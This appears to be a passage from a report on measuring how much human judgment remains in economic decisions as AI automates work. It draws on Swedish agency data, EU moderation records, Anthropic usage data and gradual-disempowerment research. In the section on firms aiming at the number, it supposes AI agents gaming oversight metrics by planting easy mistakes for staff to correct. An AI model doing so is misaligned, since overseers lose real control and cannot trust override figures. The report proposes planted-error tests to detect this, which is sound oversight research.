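None of the agencies used AI to make the 82% of decisions that were automated, and Swedish agencies have been automating decisions since the 1970s. Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026), a report to the government from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, describes how the software works. An application opens a case, and the software checks it against the agency's rules and the conditions in the law. If the information is complete and the applicant meets the conditions, the software approves the claim and pays it. Otherwise the case goes to an officer, who sees what the problem was and either adds the missing information or decides the case herself.

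Most of the automatic approvals therefore involve no open choice. The law and the agency's rules settled the outcome before the claim arrived, just as the bank manager's cut-off of 620 settled most of the bank's loans. People could be making nearly all the open choices about a benefit even if machines handle 70% of the claims.

The people who wrote the rules still deserve credit only if they would notice a fault. Riksrevisionen's auditors looked closely at the social insurance, tax and transport agencies and found that all three did little to check afterwards whether their fully automated decisions had been correct.

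The software can approve a claim alone, but a claim that fails a condition goes to an officer. An average over all claims hides this difference between approvals and refusals, although refused applicants have the most reason to care who decided.

In its annual report for 2025, Försäkringskassan states that machines decided 73% of parental benefit cases, up from 69% in 2024, and attributes the rise partly to better automatic checks. For temporary parental benefit, which parents claim when they stay at home with a sick child, the share fell from 71% to 70%. The agency had prioritised preventing wrong payments over automating more decisions, and had selected more claims for checking before payment. Temporary parental benefit was the first benefit it automated in this way, in 2005, so the human share can rise again even after twenty years of automation.

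However, a rise like this can overstate the human role. The agency uses risk profiles built from its own data to direct its checks. If a profile flags a claim and an officer then decides it, the statistics count a human decision, even though software selected the claim.

The Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate found in 2026 that more steps could be automated, but that progress is limited by the design of the rules, a shortage of reliable digital information, and old computer systems that need maintenance (Försäkringskassan summarises the findings in its reply). AI could ease the shortage of digital information by reading documents such as medical certificates, and Försäkringskassan is already working on automated document interpretation. If AI then began to judge whether a certificate was convincing, it would be making open choices. The published rate couldn't show this, because a rise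 from 73% to 80% could come from either better digital records or AI judgment.

Appeals don't show how often people corrected the software. In 2025 the agency reconsidered 4,276 decisions on temporary parental benefit and changed 71% of them, or about 3,000. Those changes amounted to 0.07% of the 4.2 million decisions made that year. Neither percentage is an override rate, because officers made some of the original decisions and the most common reason for reconsidering one was that new documents had arrived.

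### How much the weighting matters

The agency's accounts also show how much a human share can depend on decision weights. The table compares two of its benefits in 2025. (For sickness benefit, the agency counts completed periods of sick leave instead of decisions.)

| | State dental support | Sickness benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 9,487,000 | 554,000 |
| Benefits paid (million kronor) | 7,976 | 49,845 |
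| Administrative cost (million kronor) | 305 | 4,293 |

If machines made all the dental decisions and officers made all the sickness benefit decisions, people would make 5.5% of the decisions by number, but 86% weighted by the money paid and 93% weighted by administrative cost, which mostly reflects staff time. This assumption exaggerates the real difference in automation between the two benefits, since the agency has automated parts of sickness benefit too.

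The amount paid is only a rough measure of the stakes because it omits refused claims. It is still much better than a simple count of decisions, which gives a dental subsidy the same weight as months of sick pay. Because automated decisions make up a larger share of the count than of the money, an agency could choose whichever measure made it look more automated or more humane.

### Content moderation in the European Union

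The EU's Digital Services Act has produced a public record of content moderation decisions by private companies. According to *Automated Transparency* (2024), Article 24(5) requires online platforms to send each decision, with a statement of reasons, to a database run by the European Commission. Earlier transparency reports gave only totals, often covering six months or more.

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) used the statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first two months, from September to November 2023. It excluded statements about content published before August 25, when the act's obligations took effect. Each statement has a field that labels the decision "not automated", "partially automated" or "fully automated". Other fields record whether software found the post and what action the platform took, such as removing the post,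 showing it to fewer people or suspending an account.

The label "partially automated" can cover a wide range of human involvement. In an invented example, a platform reports 600 fully automated decisions, 300 partially automated ones and 100 that were not automated. The human share is 10% if moderators approved whatever the software proposed in the partially automated decisions, and 40% if the software had no effect on those decisions. Douer and Meyer's formula could narrow this range, but it requires both the software's recommendation and the final outcome, and the statement gives only the outcome.

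The field for automated detection can reveal agenda control. If software selects every post a moderator sees, her decisions can still carry the label "not automated", and only the detection field shows the software's role.

The database also omits much of what moderators do, because its list of actions has no entry for leaving a post alone. Suppose software removes 700 posts by itself and sends another 1,000 to moderators, who remove 300 and clear 700. The database would show 1,000 removals, 30% of them by people. With the cleared posts included, people made 1,000 of the 1,700 decisions, or 59%. If the moderators became more lenient and removed fewer of the posts they reviewed, the share of removals by people would fall, and the platform would seem to be automating its work.

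*Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested the database's 35 fields against ten questions about what a record of a decision should preserve. Every published statement names the platform and says whether the decision was automated, and a required text field covers the facts behind it. But no field would let an outsider work out the decision again. *Record Sufficiency* doesn't treat this as a defect, because the database exists to provide large-scale transparency and must leave out personal data.

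The database would therefore work best for studying decisions as a list to sample from. A statistician could draw a few thousand statements at random, weighted towards suspended accounts and other serious actions, and ask the platforms for the case files. She would have to ask separately for cases in which the moderators took no action.

### Usage data from AI developers

Swedish agencies and online platforms record whether software made a decision. AI developers, by contrast, can see what their software did but often not what anyone decided as a result.

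Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on samples of the use of its Claude models. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input. This includes one-off instructions, such as "translate this document", and requests followed by corrections, such as asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version.

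The same edition rates how much Claude was left to decide for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). A request can be automated but involve little autonomy, or the reverse. Anthropic gives translation as an example of an automated request, but translations are among the outputs with the least autonomy because the original text largely determines the answer. Building a website leaves Claude far more to decide, even if the user comments at every stage. The autonomy rating is therefore more useful than the automation measure for an account of decisions.

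Autonomy depends heavily on the product people use. It was higher in Claude Code, a tool for long-running work, than in the chat and Cowork products for 26 of 31 types of output. The average gap was 0.37 points. Anthropic attributes about two-thirds of it to people delegating more on the same tasks and the rest to a different mix of tasks. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. More capable models explain only part of the autonomy gap, which was still 0.26 points among sessions that used Anthropic's Sonnet models.

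These ratings can't be converted into human scores, because nobody has established that a rating of 4 leaves the user half as much of the decision as a rating of 2. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) says it produced its measures, including autonomy, by asking its AI model Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. This is practical for a million conversations, but if a new model judged autonomy differently, the index could change even if people worked the same way.

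Claude produced 1.34 times as much output per turn in conversations about the tasks of higher-paid occupations as in those about the tasks of the lowest-paid, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. Anthropic suggests that AI is assisting higher-paid workers more than replacing them. That is reasonable, but a longer conversation doesn't prove that the user exercised more judgment.

A larger problem is that the transcript usually ends before anyone acts. The most common outputs in chat and Cowork were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). A supermarket buyer who asks for guidance on two dairies may follow it, ignore it or show it to a colleague who decides, and the transcript would look the same in all three cases.

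### Who is in the developer's sample

Anthropic's data cover Claude users, who may differ from people who use other AI systems or none. The company's figures for business customers include only requests that reach it directly, so they would exclude firms that use Claude through another company's cloud service. About 35% of weekday chat and Cowork conversations are personal, as are almost half of weekend ones, so a statistician would have to remove these before assigning the rest to industries.

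The company also surveyed a random sample of users with at least five sessions in the period and linked about 9,700 responses to the respondents' sessions. Roughly 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The share of sessions that were automated was 7.3 percentage points lower for women than for men in similar occupations, so a sample with more women would probably show less automation.

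Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic says this is consistent with managers using Claude mainly for other work. The index contains little about the major corporate decisions that Kulveit and colleagues most want to track.

Trends are also hard to read because people move between products. The Decoder, reporting on the previous edition, says coding was still the most common use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, but was moving from the chat website to the channel developers use to build Claude into their own software. Suppose people automate 80% of coding conversations and 40% of all others, and coding makes up 40 of every 100 conversations on the website. The automated share is 56%. If half of the coding moves elsewhere, the website's share falls to 50%, even though people are delegating as much as before. In June, Anthropic also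 switched from sampling a single week to continuous daily sampling, so comparisons with earlier editions need care.

### Why AI steps cluster together

None of these records follows a piece of work from one step to the next, so they can't show how many steps it goes through without a human decision. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, give a reason to expect long runs of such steps. In their model, a firm can have a person do a step, have AI do it and a person check the result, or let AI pass its output straight to another AI step. They call a run of AI steps with one human check at the end a chain.

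Suppose a data scientist has AI find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and she checks only the report. Having AI find the data gives her nothing extra to check, whereas if she found it herself, the work would have to wait for a person once more. The firm may therefore give AI a step that a person does better, simply because AI already does the steps around it.

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with a two-step job. The first step is short but needs an expert, and AI often fails at it. The second is long and easy for AI. The cost of each arrangement combines the time a worker spends with the skill the work requires. It depends on AI quality, α, the probability that AI succeeds at a task of standard difficulty.

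| Arrangement | Cost | At α = 0.75 | At α = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do both steps | 18 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| Expert does the first step, AI the second | 10 + 2/α | 12.7 | 12.5 |
| AI does both, with one check at the end | 2/α⁷ | 15.0 | 9.5 |

The power of 7 appears because the first step is six times as difficult as a standard task and the second is standard, and AI has to succeed at both. A small improvement in AI makes the chain the cheapest arrangement, and the expert's step disappears all at once. Yet AI is still poor at that step. At α = 0.80, using AI for it separately, under an expert's supervision, would cost about 24, compared with 10 for the expert alone. (Both figures include the time the expert spends handing the work over.)

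If firms behave like this, the human share of decisions could stay almost level while AI improves and then drop suddenly. The remaining human check would also cover more decisions than before. For example, a data scientist who reads the final report may catch a clumsy sentence but not notice that AI left out half the customers when it gathered the data.

To test the idea, Demirer and colleagues used about 18,000 tasks from the O*NET database. They labelled a task as done by AI if it appeared in usable data from an early edition of Anthropic's index, and had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. Runs of consecutive AI tasks were short, averaging 1.45 tasks, but longer than in 1,000 versions of the data with the order shuffled and another 1,000 with the AI labels reassigned at random.

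A task was about 12 percentage points more likely to be done by AI when AI also did the task immediately before or after it. When the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations, the effect fell to 4 or 5 points, and tasks two places away made practically no difference. Occupations also used AI for fewer of their AI-suitable tasks when those tasks were scattered.

This is good evidence that AI tasks cluster, but weaker evidence that work is done without human decisions, because the runs include tasks in which a person checked or revised the output. When the researchers looked only at tasks labelled as automated, the effects were smaller and often statistically insignificant. The data also describe whole occupations, so one person may have used Claude for the first task in a run while someone at another firm used it for the second. The order of the tasks is an estimate too,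 though the main results held up when the researchers tried ten other ways of asking for it.

Even modest clustering can make stretches with no human decision more common. Suppose AI makes 40% of the decisions in a process. If those decisions were scattered at random, three in a row would all be made by AI 6.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If another AI decision follows an AI decision 60% of the time, this rises to 14.4% (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6). The average human share is 60% in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. To find such stretches, a statistician would need logs that track each case under one ID number from start to finish and record every point at which a person could have changed the outcome.

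### Why the shares can't be averaged

The four sources count different things, and each leaves out a different part of the human contribution.

| Source | What it counts | What makes it automated | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish agencies | Decisions on individual cases | No official takes part | Software that prepares or selects cases for officials |
| EU platforms | Actions against posts and accounts | The platform chooses one of three labels | Posts that moderators review and leave alone |
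| Anthropic | Conversations | The user gives little or no further input | What the user does with the answer |
| Demirer and colleagues | Types of task in an occupation | AI does the task, with or without a human check | Whether the same firm uses AI for neighbouring tasks |

Suppose a benefits officer pastes a claim into an AI assistant, asks whether to approve it and copies the answer into the file. The Swedish auditors would not count this as an automated decision, because an official took part. A platform using the EU's labels might call it partially automated. Anthropic would probably classify the conversation as automated, because the officer gave one instruction and added nothing. If she copies every answer, her human score is 0, although all her decisions would count as human in the Swedish figures.

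An average of the sources would therefore mostly reflect how many cases came from each. Even two figures from the same country may not be comparable. The Swedish share of 82% in 2019 covers 13 agencies, while the 73% share in 2025 covers only parental benefit, so the lower figure is not evidence of a retreat from automation.

The records could still supply comparable samples. A statistician could draw 1,000 cases from each organisation and ask, for every sample, whether more than one outcome was possible, what the software proposed, and how often a person changed it. She might have to exclude most of the Swedish agencies' automated cases because only one outcome was possible. She would have to ask the AI developer's customers about their cases, since only they know what happened after the conversation ended.

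## Turning the account into an indicator

A statistical office that built this account for even three industries would have dozens of figures, and newspapers and ministers would quote one. *I started with a workplace question*, a forum post about reliance on AI at work, calls for indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people retain, with thresholds for concern. The office would have to choose which figures to publish as indicators, and that choice could change the result more than a real shift in who decides would.

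### One number or several

A single number is easy to quote, but it can hide changes in its components that cancel out. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes one for culture, the Cultural Human Influence Index, which is a weighted average of four scores between 0 and 1. Three of them measure what share of the culture audiences consume is made by humans, what share of the decisions about what reaches them is made by humans, and what share of their socialising time is spent with humans. The fourth compares the diversity of AI-made culture with that of human-made culture.

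Suppose the four scores have equal weights. If the human share of production falls from 0.8 to 0.6 while the diversity of AI output rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the index doesn't change. If AI made all of a country's culture, chose who saw it and had replaced all human company, but its output was as varied as people's had been, the index would still be 0.25.

Sahoo partly guards against this by requiring a regulatory review whenever any one score falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months. But that rule could miss a slow decline. With a limit of 5 points, a score that fell by 4 points a year would lose 20 points in five years without a review. A second limit on the total fall since a fixed base year would catch such a decline.

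For this reason, *The Agentic Economy* reports its indicators separately instead of combining them into a single index. The drawback is that if the office doesn't name a headline figure, others will choose one, and a government with ten indicators can quote whichever one improved.

Indices of democracy have faced a related problem. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a blog essay, argues that older indices rely too much on expert opinion to convince a sceptic. Metaculus, a forecasting site, bases its *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* on forecasts instead. Political scientists chose 39 indicators in six areas, such as electoral integrity and civil liberties, and the site's users predict the answers to specific questions. Forecasters could also predict the next human share, which would help because input-output tables appear so late. The office would still need to publish the real figure eventually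 so that people could check the predictions.

The headline figure could be the average human share across the supply chain or the lowest share at any stage. The embodied human share is an average, so a product can score 50% because people make half the decisions at every stage, or because they make all of them at some stages and none at others. Reporting the lowest share would distinguish these cases, but it would also give almost every product the same score. In the example economy of retail, logistics and software, the lowest share is 10% for all three products because every industry's supply chain includes software.

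A better figure to report alongside the average is the share of a product's decision weight that comes from industries where people make less than a quarter of the decisions. For retail, only software is below that cut-off, and it accounts for 5.31 of the 18.57 cents, or 29%. The cut-off is arbitrary, since an industry counts in full if people make 24% of its decisions and not at all if they make 26%, so this share wouldn't work well as the headline figure.

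### How much the weights matter

Retail's embodied human share is 54.7% if we assume that software firms' decisions have 20 cents at stake per dollar of output. Another statistician might also count the stakes for everyone who depends on the software and arrive at 100 cents. The table shows the decisions behind a dollar of retail sales under each assumption.

| | Software at 20 cents | Software at 100 cents |
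|---|---|---|
| Retail decisions (cents) | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Logistics decisions (cents) | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Software decisions (cents) | 5.31 | 26.53 |
| All decisions (cents) | 18.57 | 39.80 |
| Human part (cents) | 10.16 | 12.29 |
| Embodied human share | 54.7% | 30.9% |

The share falls by almost 24 points, although nobody in the economy has done anything differently. If the office switched from the first estimate to the second between two annual releases, people would think human decision-making had collapsed. The office should therefore keep the weights fixed for several years and recalculate the earlier figures whenever it changes them.

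Trends are safer to publish than levels, because wrong weights distort them less. But when industries move in opposite directions, the weights can determine whether the trend is up or down. Suppose shops give some decisions back to their staff, which raises retail's direct human share from 80% to 84%, while software's falls from 10% to 5%. With software at 20 cents, retail's embodied share rises from 54.7% to 55.5%. With software at 100 cents, it falls from 30.9% to 28.5%. The office should calculate the trend both ways and announce a rise or a fall only if both results show it.

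Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to set the weights of the cultural index and to document their choices publicly. Assemblies could also make some of the choices in an account of decisions, such as whether to weight decisions by money or by the number of people affected. That is a question about what matters, and citizens can answer it as well as statisticians can. But how much money depends on a software firm's decisions is a factual question, which a vote can't settle.

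The published range should cover choices like these as well as sampling error. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models rate 18,796 work tasks by how much of each an AI agent could take over. From these ratings, they estimate that agents could take over at least part of the work in tasks that make up 35.2% of working time worldwide, but that the tasks agents could complete without help make up only 2.5%. The larger figure includes tasks in which a person must still do an essential step or correct the result.

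They also give statistical intervals. For example, they estimate that the share agents could at least partly do rises by 7.23 points (interval 6.52 to 7.83) for each unit increase in the logarithm of national income per person. Such intervals don't account for the 33-point gap between the two definitions. Publishing both headline figures, as they do, shows much more of the uncertainty.

The choice of input-output table adds further uncertainty. *Explaining value chain differences in MRIO databases through structural path decomposition* compares four international databases that researchers use for carbon footprints, to find the supply paths behind their different results. An office that traced decisions through imports could run the calculation on two databases and publish both results.

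### Splitting a change into causes

Suppose carriers hand more of their decisions to AI, so that the direct human share in logistics falls from 50% to 20%. In the same year, shops increase their software purchases from 20 to 40 cents per dollar of sales. Retail's embodied human share falls from 54.7% to 42.1%. A government would want to know how much of this 12.6-point drop came from each change, since rules for carriers would not affect shops' software purchases.

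Structural decomposition, which Los and colleagues used for management jobs, can divide the drop among the changes behind it, but each change's share again depends on which one is calculated first.

| Order of the changes | Due to automation in logistics (points) | Due to more software purchases (points) | Total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation first | −5.3 | −7.3 | −12.6 |
| Software purchases first | −4.6 | −8.0 | −12.6 |
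| Average | −4.9 | −7.7 | −12.6 |

Automation in logistics has a smaller effect when it comes second because the extra software has already increased the total decision weight, making the carriers' decisions a smaller share of it. Neither order is more correct, which is the reason for averaging them.

The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of causes, from 6 for three causes to 120 for five. Analysts often average one order and its reverse, a shortcut that did better than the alternatives in tests on Danish and Dutch tables. Suppose the office raises software's decision intensity from 20 to 100 cents in the same year, so that the share falls by 32.6 points in total. Averaging all six orders attributes 3.5 points to automation in logistics, 7.1 to software purchases and 21.9 to the new intensity, and the shortcut gives the same figures to one decimal place.

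A decomposition can therefore distinguish a change of method from changes in the economy, as long as the office lists the new weights as a separate cause. The 21.9 points would be a finding about the economy if the stakes in software had really risen fivefold, but a revision if the office had only improved its estimate of those stakes.

These causes come from the arithmetic of the decomposition and may not be what actually produced the drop. For example, the carriers may have automated because the shops' new software sends orders too fast for human planners. The shops' purchases would then have caused the whole drop, but the decomposition would still assign 4.9 points to logistics. A rise in software prices would also look like larger purchases unless the statistician adjusted software's decision intensity.

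### What existing indices count

Several researchers have proposed or begun to build indicators of AI's growing role, but none of them follows decisions through supply chains.

*Tracking AI Influence*, the online dashboard, tracks how much influence AI gains. This doesn't quite show how much influence people keep, because AI agents could make many new decisions that nobody made before while people kept making all of theirs.

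David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, described a more ambitious project in an interview recorded in August 2025 and posted by Wilbin. He said that Deger Turan, the head of Metaculus, and others were trying to make a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud called the underlying claims very hard to pin down, because researchers have to define what it means for a group to want something and work out what would have happened otherwise. An account of decisions avoids the first difficulty by counting choices instead of wishes, but it can't show whether the outcomes served anyone. None of the three indexes listed on Metaculus's website tracks gradual disempowerment. They cover the spread of AI, readiness for human-level AI by 2030 and American democracy.

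*The Agentic Economy*, from May 2026, gathers existing figures. The share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, and factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024. The paper distinguishes using AI, building it into regular work and letting it carry out or coordinate tasks itself, and acknowledges that its data mostly cover the first. It also outlines a future index of "coordination friction", but gives no values for it. The index would add up problems including delays, disputes, AI errors, gaps in audit records and the burden of human overrides. An account of human judgment would have to treat overrides differently, since a firm could lower its friction score by preventing staff from overruling the AI.

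Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ask whether people can afford to check what AI does. In their model, a task belongs to the "verifiable share" if it meets two conditions:

cost to automate < wage, and cost to verify < verification budget

The verification budget is the most anyone would pay to have the result checked. Checking costs more when mistakes take longer to appear. A programmer can see some errors in milliseconds, but an investor may wait years to learn that a decision was bad. Experts can lower the cost because their experience often lets them foresee the outcome, but they also charge more.

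The verifiable share is a variable in a model, and the paper doesn't measure it in a real economy. As a warning sign, it could also move in the wrong direction. Suppose AI is cheap enough to do 40 of an economy's 100 equally important tasks, and people can afford to check 30 of those, so the verifiable share is 30%. If AI then becomes cheap enough to do 70 tasks, and people can afford to check 45 of them, the share rises to 45%, but the number of automated tasks that nobody can afford to check also rises, from 10 to 25. A better warning sign would be the fraction of automated tasks that people can afford to check, which falls from 75% to 64% in this example.

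The table compares these proposals with the index of what agents could do and the cultural index. (Moon and Boudreaux's coalition measures apply to power within one organisation or group.)

| Proposal | What it counts | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| *Tracking AI Influence* | Signs of AI's influence across society | How much influence people keep |
| Gradual Disempowerment Index | The loss of human agency, as its aim | Published values |
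| *The Agentic Economy* | AI investment and adoption, robots, electricity and jobs | What firms let AI decide |
| Catalini and colleagues' verifiable share | Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to check | Whether anyone checks them |
| Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's index | Tasks that agents could take over | Whether firms have handed them over |
| Sahoo's cultural index | Human shares of culture and company, and the diversity of AI output | Most business decisions |

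Some of these would still be useful alongside an account of decisions. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's ratings could show which industries have the most left to hand over. They also record what keeps a task from being fully delegable, including laws that require a person to perform or sign the work. An office could look for rubber-stamping first where the law requires a signature, because firms there have a reason to make signing as quick as possible.

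### When firms aim at the number

Suppose a government requires people to approve at least half of supermarkets' pricing decisions. A supermarket could comply within a day by adding an approval button and paying someone to press it. The human score would expose this, but if the government made the score the target instead, the supermarket could raise it by telling staff to reject a few prices at random.

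This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the follow-up post to the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, co-author Douglas lists the problem among the open questions about indicators. Douglas expects red tape against gradual disempowerment to be "basically doomed in the long term" but "pretty crucial in the short term", and says it depends on finding barriers that are easy to observe, useful and feasible. A required approval is easy to observe and feasible, but often useless.

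Sahoo's index would have the same weakness. When a person oversees software that chooses what audiences see, the index counts that oversight as meaningful only if the person can overrule the software and does so more often than a set minimum. If the minimum were 3%, a platform could meet it by telling its editors to reject four recommendations in every hundred. The rule would also penalise a platform whose editors rarely had a good reason to object.

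AI agents might game the measure without any manager asking them to. Catalini and colleagues argue that where people lack the resources to check the results, agents will pursue the measured target at the expense of what people wanted. An agent told to keep the override rate at 5% could put obvious mistakes into 5% of its proposals. Staff would correct them and feel useful, while the agent still made every decision that mattered.

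Firms can also change what they count. *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, a post by one of the paper's co-authors, advises reading AI companies' reports on how people use their products with some suspicion, because the companies have an incentive to adjust the boundaries between categories. It gives the example of an OpenAI study that put relationships and personal reflection in the same broad category as games and role-play. Similarly, a supermarket could remove its agent's choices of supplier from the account by describing them as the application of a fixed rule.

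No single check would catch all of these tricks, but each trick leaves at least one figure unimproved.

| Trick | Figure it improves | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve everything | Number of human approvals | The human score |
| Staff reject proposals at random | Human score | Planted errors, which staff overrule no more often than sound proposals |
| The agent adds easy mistakes | Human score, and the catch rate for easy errors | Harder errors planted by an outside tester |
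| The firm relabels open choices as fixed rules | Human share | An audit of the decisions the firm left out |
| The firm moves automated decisions to a supplier | Direct human share | Embodied human share |

For the audit, an outside tester could apply the two-person test for open choices to a sample of the decisions the supermarket says its rules settled.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also recommends planting errors unannounced to find rubber-stamping. A reply to the post warns that such tests tend to cover the failures that are easiest to specify. They can miss a loan officer who notices a problem but keeps quiet because she fears liability, or a bank that takes weeks to act on an officer's report. The tester should therefore record whether the officer spotted the planted error, whether the bank corrected it, and how quickly.

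The post also suggests testing whether people can predict what a system will do. A supermarket buyer could write down which dairy she expects her agent to choose before she sees its proposal. Bad predictions would make it doubtful that she could notice when the agent went wrong, though good ones wouldn't prove that she controls it. An agent that planted easy mistakes for her to fix wouldn't improve the accuracy of her predictions.

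These defences cost money, and firms would learn to anticipate them, so testers would have to vary the errors from year to year. Firms would need legal protection before taking part, and that protection would also reduce their incentive to cheat. A regulator that wanted to enforce human review could run its own inspections.

Governments may have their own reasons to prefer a flattering figure. Douglas points out that they might have incentives to reduce human influence in the long run. An independent office that announced its methods before collecting the data would be harder to pressure.

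### A small set of published figures

The next table shows what an office might publish for retail in the three-industry economy. Year 1 is the original economy. In year 2, carriers have automated more decisions and shops have doubled their software purchases per dollar of sales. The catch rates are additional invented figures.

| Figure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied human share (headline) | 54.7% | 42.1% | How far purchases depend on human decisions |
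| The same, with software's decision intensity at 100 cents | 30.9% | 22.2% | Whether the trend depends on the weights |
| Direct human share in retail, logistics and software | 80%, 50%, 10% | 80%, 20%, 10% | Where people have stopped deciding |
| Decision weight from industries where people make under a quarter of decisions | 29% | 56% | Whether heavily automated industries are hiding behind the average |
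| Causes of the change in the headline | | Logistics −4.9 points, software purchases −7.7 | Which policies might affect it |
| Hard planted errors that staff catch | 60% | 45% | Whether the reported human part is real |

For a whole country, the headline figure could cover everything that households buy, with separate figures for groups such as food, housing and health care. The direct shares would matter most to regulators of particular industries. The office should report the catch rate separately, even if it has already used that rate to correct the human scores, because the catch rate could fall before the override rate does. This could happen if staff still reject proposals but have become worse at judging them.

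The office could report a range for the second year instead of a single percentage. It could say that the human share of decisions behind retail purchases fell by about 9 to 13 points, depending on the weight given to software, and that shops' larger software purchases explain more than half of the fall under either weight.

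## Testing whether the indicator would detect gradual disempowerment

If a statistical office announced that the human share of decisions behind retail purchases had fallen by 9 to 13 points, ministers would want to know whether to worry. The fall would be a warning of gradual disempowerment only if three claims were true:

1. When people lose influence over the economy, the human share falls.
2. Few other changes make it fall as much.
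3. It falls while people can still win the influence back.

Nobody has tested these claims, because nobody appears to have calculated the share for a real economy. But we can use invented figures to work out where each claim is weakest.

Suppose people are losing influence in 20 of every 100 countries. The human share falls sharply in 16 of those 20, but also in 24 of the other 80, where people have delegated a lot of work and lost no influence. A sharp fall therefore means only a 40% chance that people are losing influence. Now suppose the office also plants errors, and staff do badly at catching them in 80% of the countries where people are losing influence and 10% of the others. After a sharp fall, the chance rises to 84% if staff do badly and drops to 13% if they do well, provided the two measures don't tend to be wrong about the same countries. The human share could therefore be useful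 despite many false alarms, as long as the office combined it with other tests.

### People who delegate and lose nothing

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If everyone had AI write all their code, people might lose nothing important, and many would be pleased with how much work it did for them. This objection applies to the human share because that share falls whenever an agent takes over an open choice, regardless of who benefits.

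The post recommends interviewing people who use AI in a given industry. It also mentions formal measures of power, which roughly measure how well someone could achieve a wide range of goals from their current position. But having many options doesn't give someone much power if they don't know how to use them. The post's example is an AI that gives someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons.

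To turn this idea into a test, an office could give a supermarket buyer ten randomly chosen goals, such as halving the milk the shop throws away, and see how many she can achieve with and without her agent. If she manages four alone and nine with the agent, it has made her more powerful, even if her human score is low. If five years later she still manages nine with the agent but only one without it, she is as powerful as before but much more dependent on it.

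A falling share can also mean better decisions. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared predictions by experts with predictions from statistical formulas. Collins (2026) says in *A gradual disempowerment reading list* that much research since then has shown that statistical prediction can outperform human judgment in some fields. Collins has argued for handing more decisions to AI, but also worries that competition between companies and states could push people out of decision-making completely.

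Suppose loan officers are right about 75% of the bank's 30,000 borderline applications and a formula is right about 85%. Switching to the formula prevents 3,000 mistakes a year and lowers the human share. If a government forced the bank to raise the share again, the mistakes would return.

This is a good reason not to treat every fall as a loss, but it doesn't show that people keep their influence. Researchers can compare a formula with an expert only if they can check the answer later, for example by seeing who repaid. That comparison tests prediction, but it doesn't settle who should decide how bad each kind of mistake is. The bank could use the formula to predict defaults and still have people set the cut-off. People may also make bad decisions even when they use a good formula. Collins lists a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people with an imperfect decision aid did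 worse than people with none.

The office could therefore publish, alongside the human share, how well decisions met goals that people set in advance. A fall in the share would be less worrying if borrowers and lenders both did better by those goals.

Owners and voters might also keep control of the goals while AI made every other decision. In the interview posted by Wilbin, David Duvenaud responds that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly failed to share in an enormous new source of wealth. He adds that kings began with absolute power and ended up as figureheads. The aristocrats' example shows that owners can lose influence without anyone seizing their property. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the aristocrats lost influence to other people with their own ambitions, while AI agents might keep following their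 owners' instructions.

The office could check directly whether voters still have control by recording what happens after a vote. If parliament changes a lending rule and 95% of the affected loans comply within a month, voters still control that part of the banks' behaviour, even if AI agents decide every loan. If only half comply after two years, voters still have the right to decide the rule but much less power over how banks lend.

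### Losses that wouldn't lower the share

People can also lose influence while the human share stays high. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux describes a threshold at which AI has shaped all the options people see. People would still make every final choice, but he thinks they would no longer be in charge.

The size of this error depends on whether the statistician counts from the full list of options or counts only the final choice. When an agent cut 20 dairies to a shortlist of two, the managers' human score was about 0.23. If shop staff make half of their decisions from shortlists like that, retail's direct human share is 80% counting only the final choice, but 49% counting from the full list. The embodied share drops from 54.7% to about 38%. The questionnaire for firms should therefore also ask what share of decisions, by value, staff make from a list that AI has prepared.

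AI could also change what people want. *Who's in Charge?* describes how teams of people and AI might produce work that expresses different values from those of people working alone, yet still win business by being more efficient. A manager in such a team could often overrule her AI assistant and score highly on the indicator, even though the assistant had gradually changed her priorities. To detect this, researchers could randomly assign managers to assistants from two companies and compare their priorities a year later. They would also need a group without an assistant, in case both products pushed managers in the same direction. Such a group may become hard to recruit.

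Politics and culture are mostly outside the input-output table. *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a post by a co-author of the original paper, says one could argue that people are already losing influence through advertising, corporate media and money in politics. The co-author finds it unclear how far back to go. If the losses began decades ago, an account that started in 2026 would have an already reduced level of influence as its baseline.

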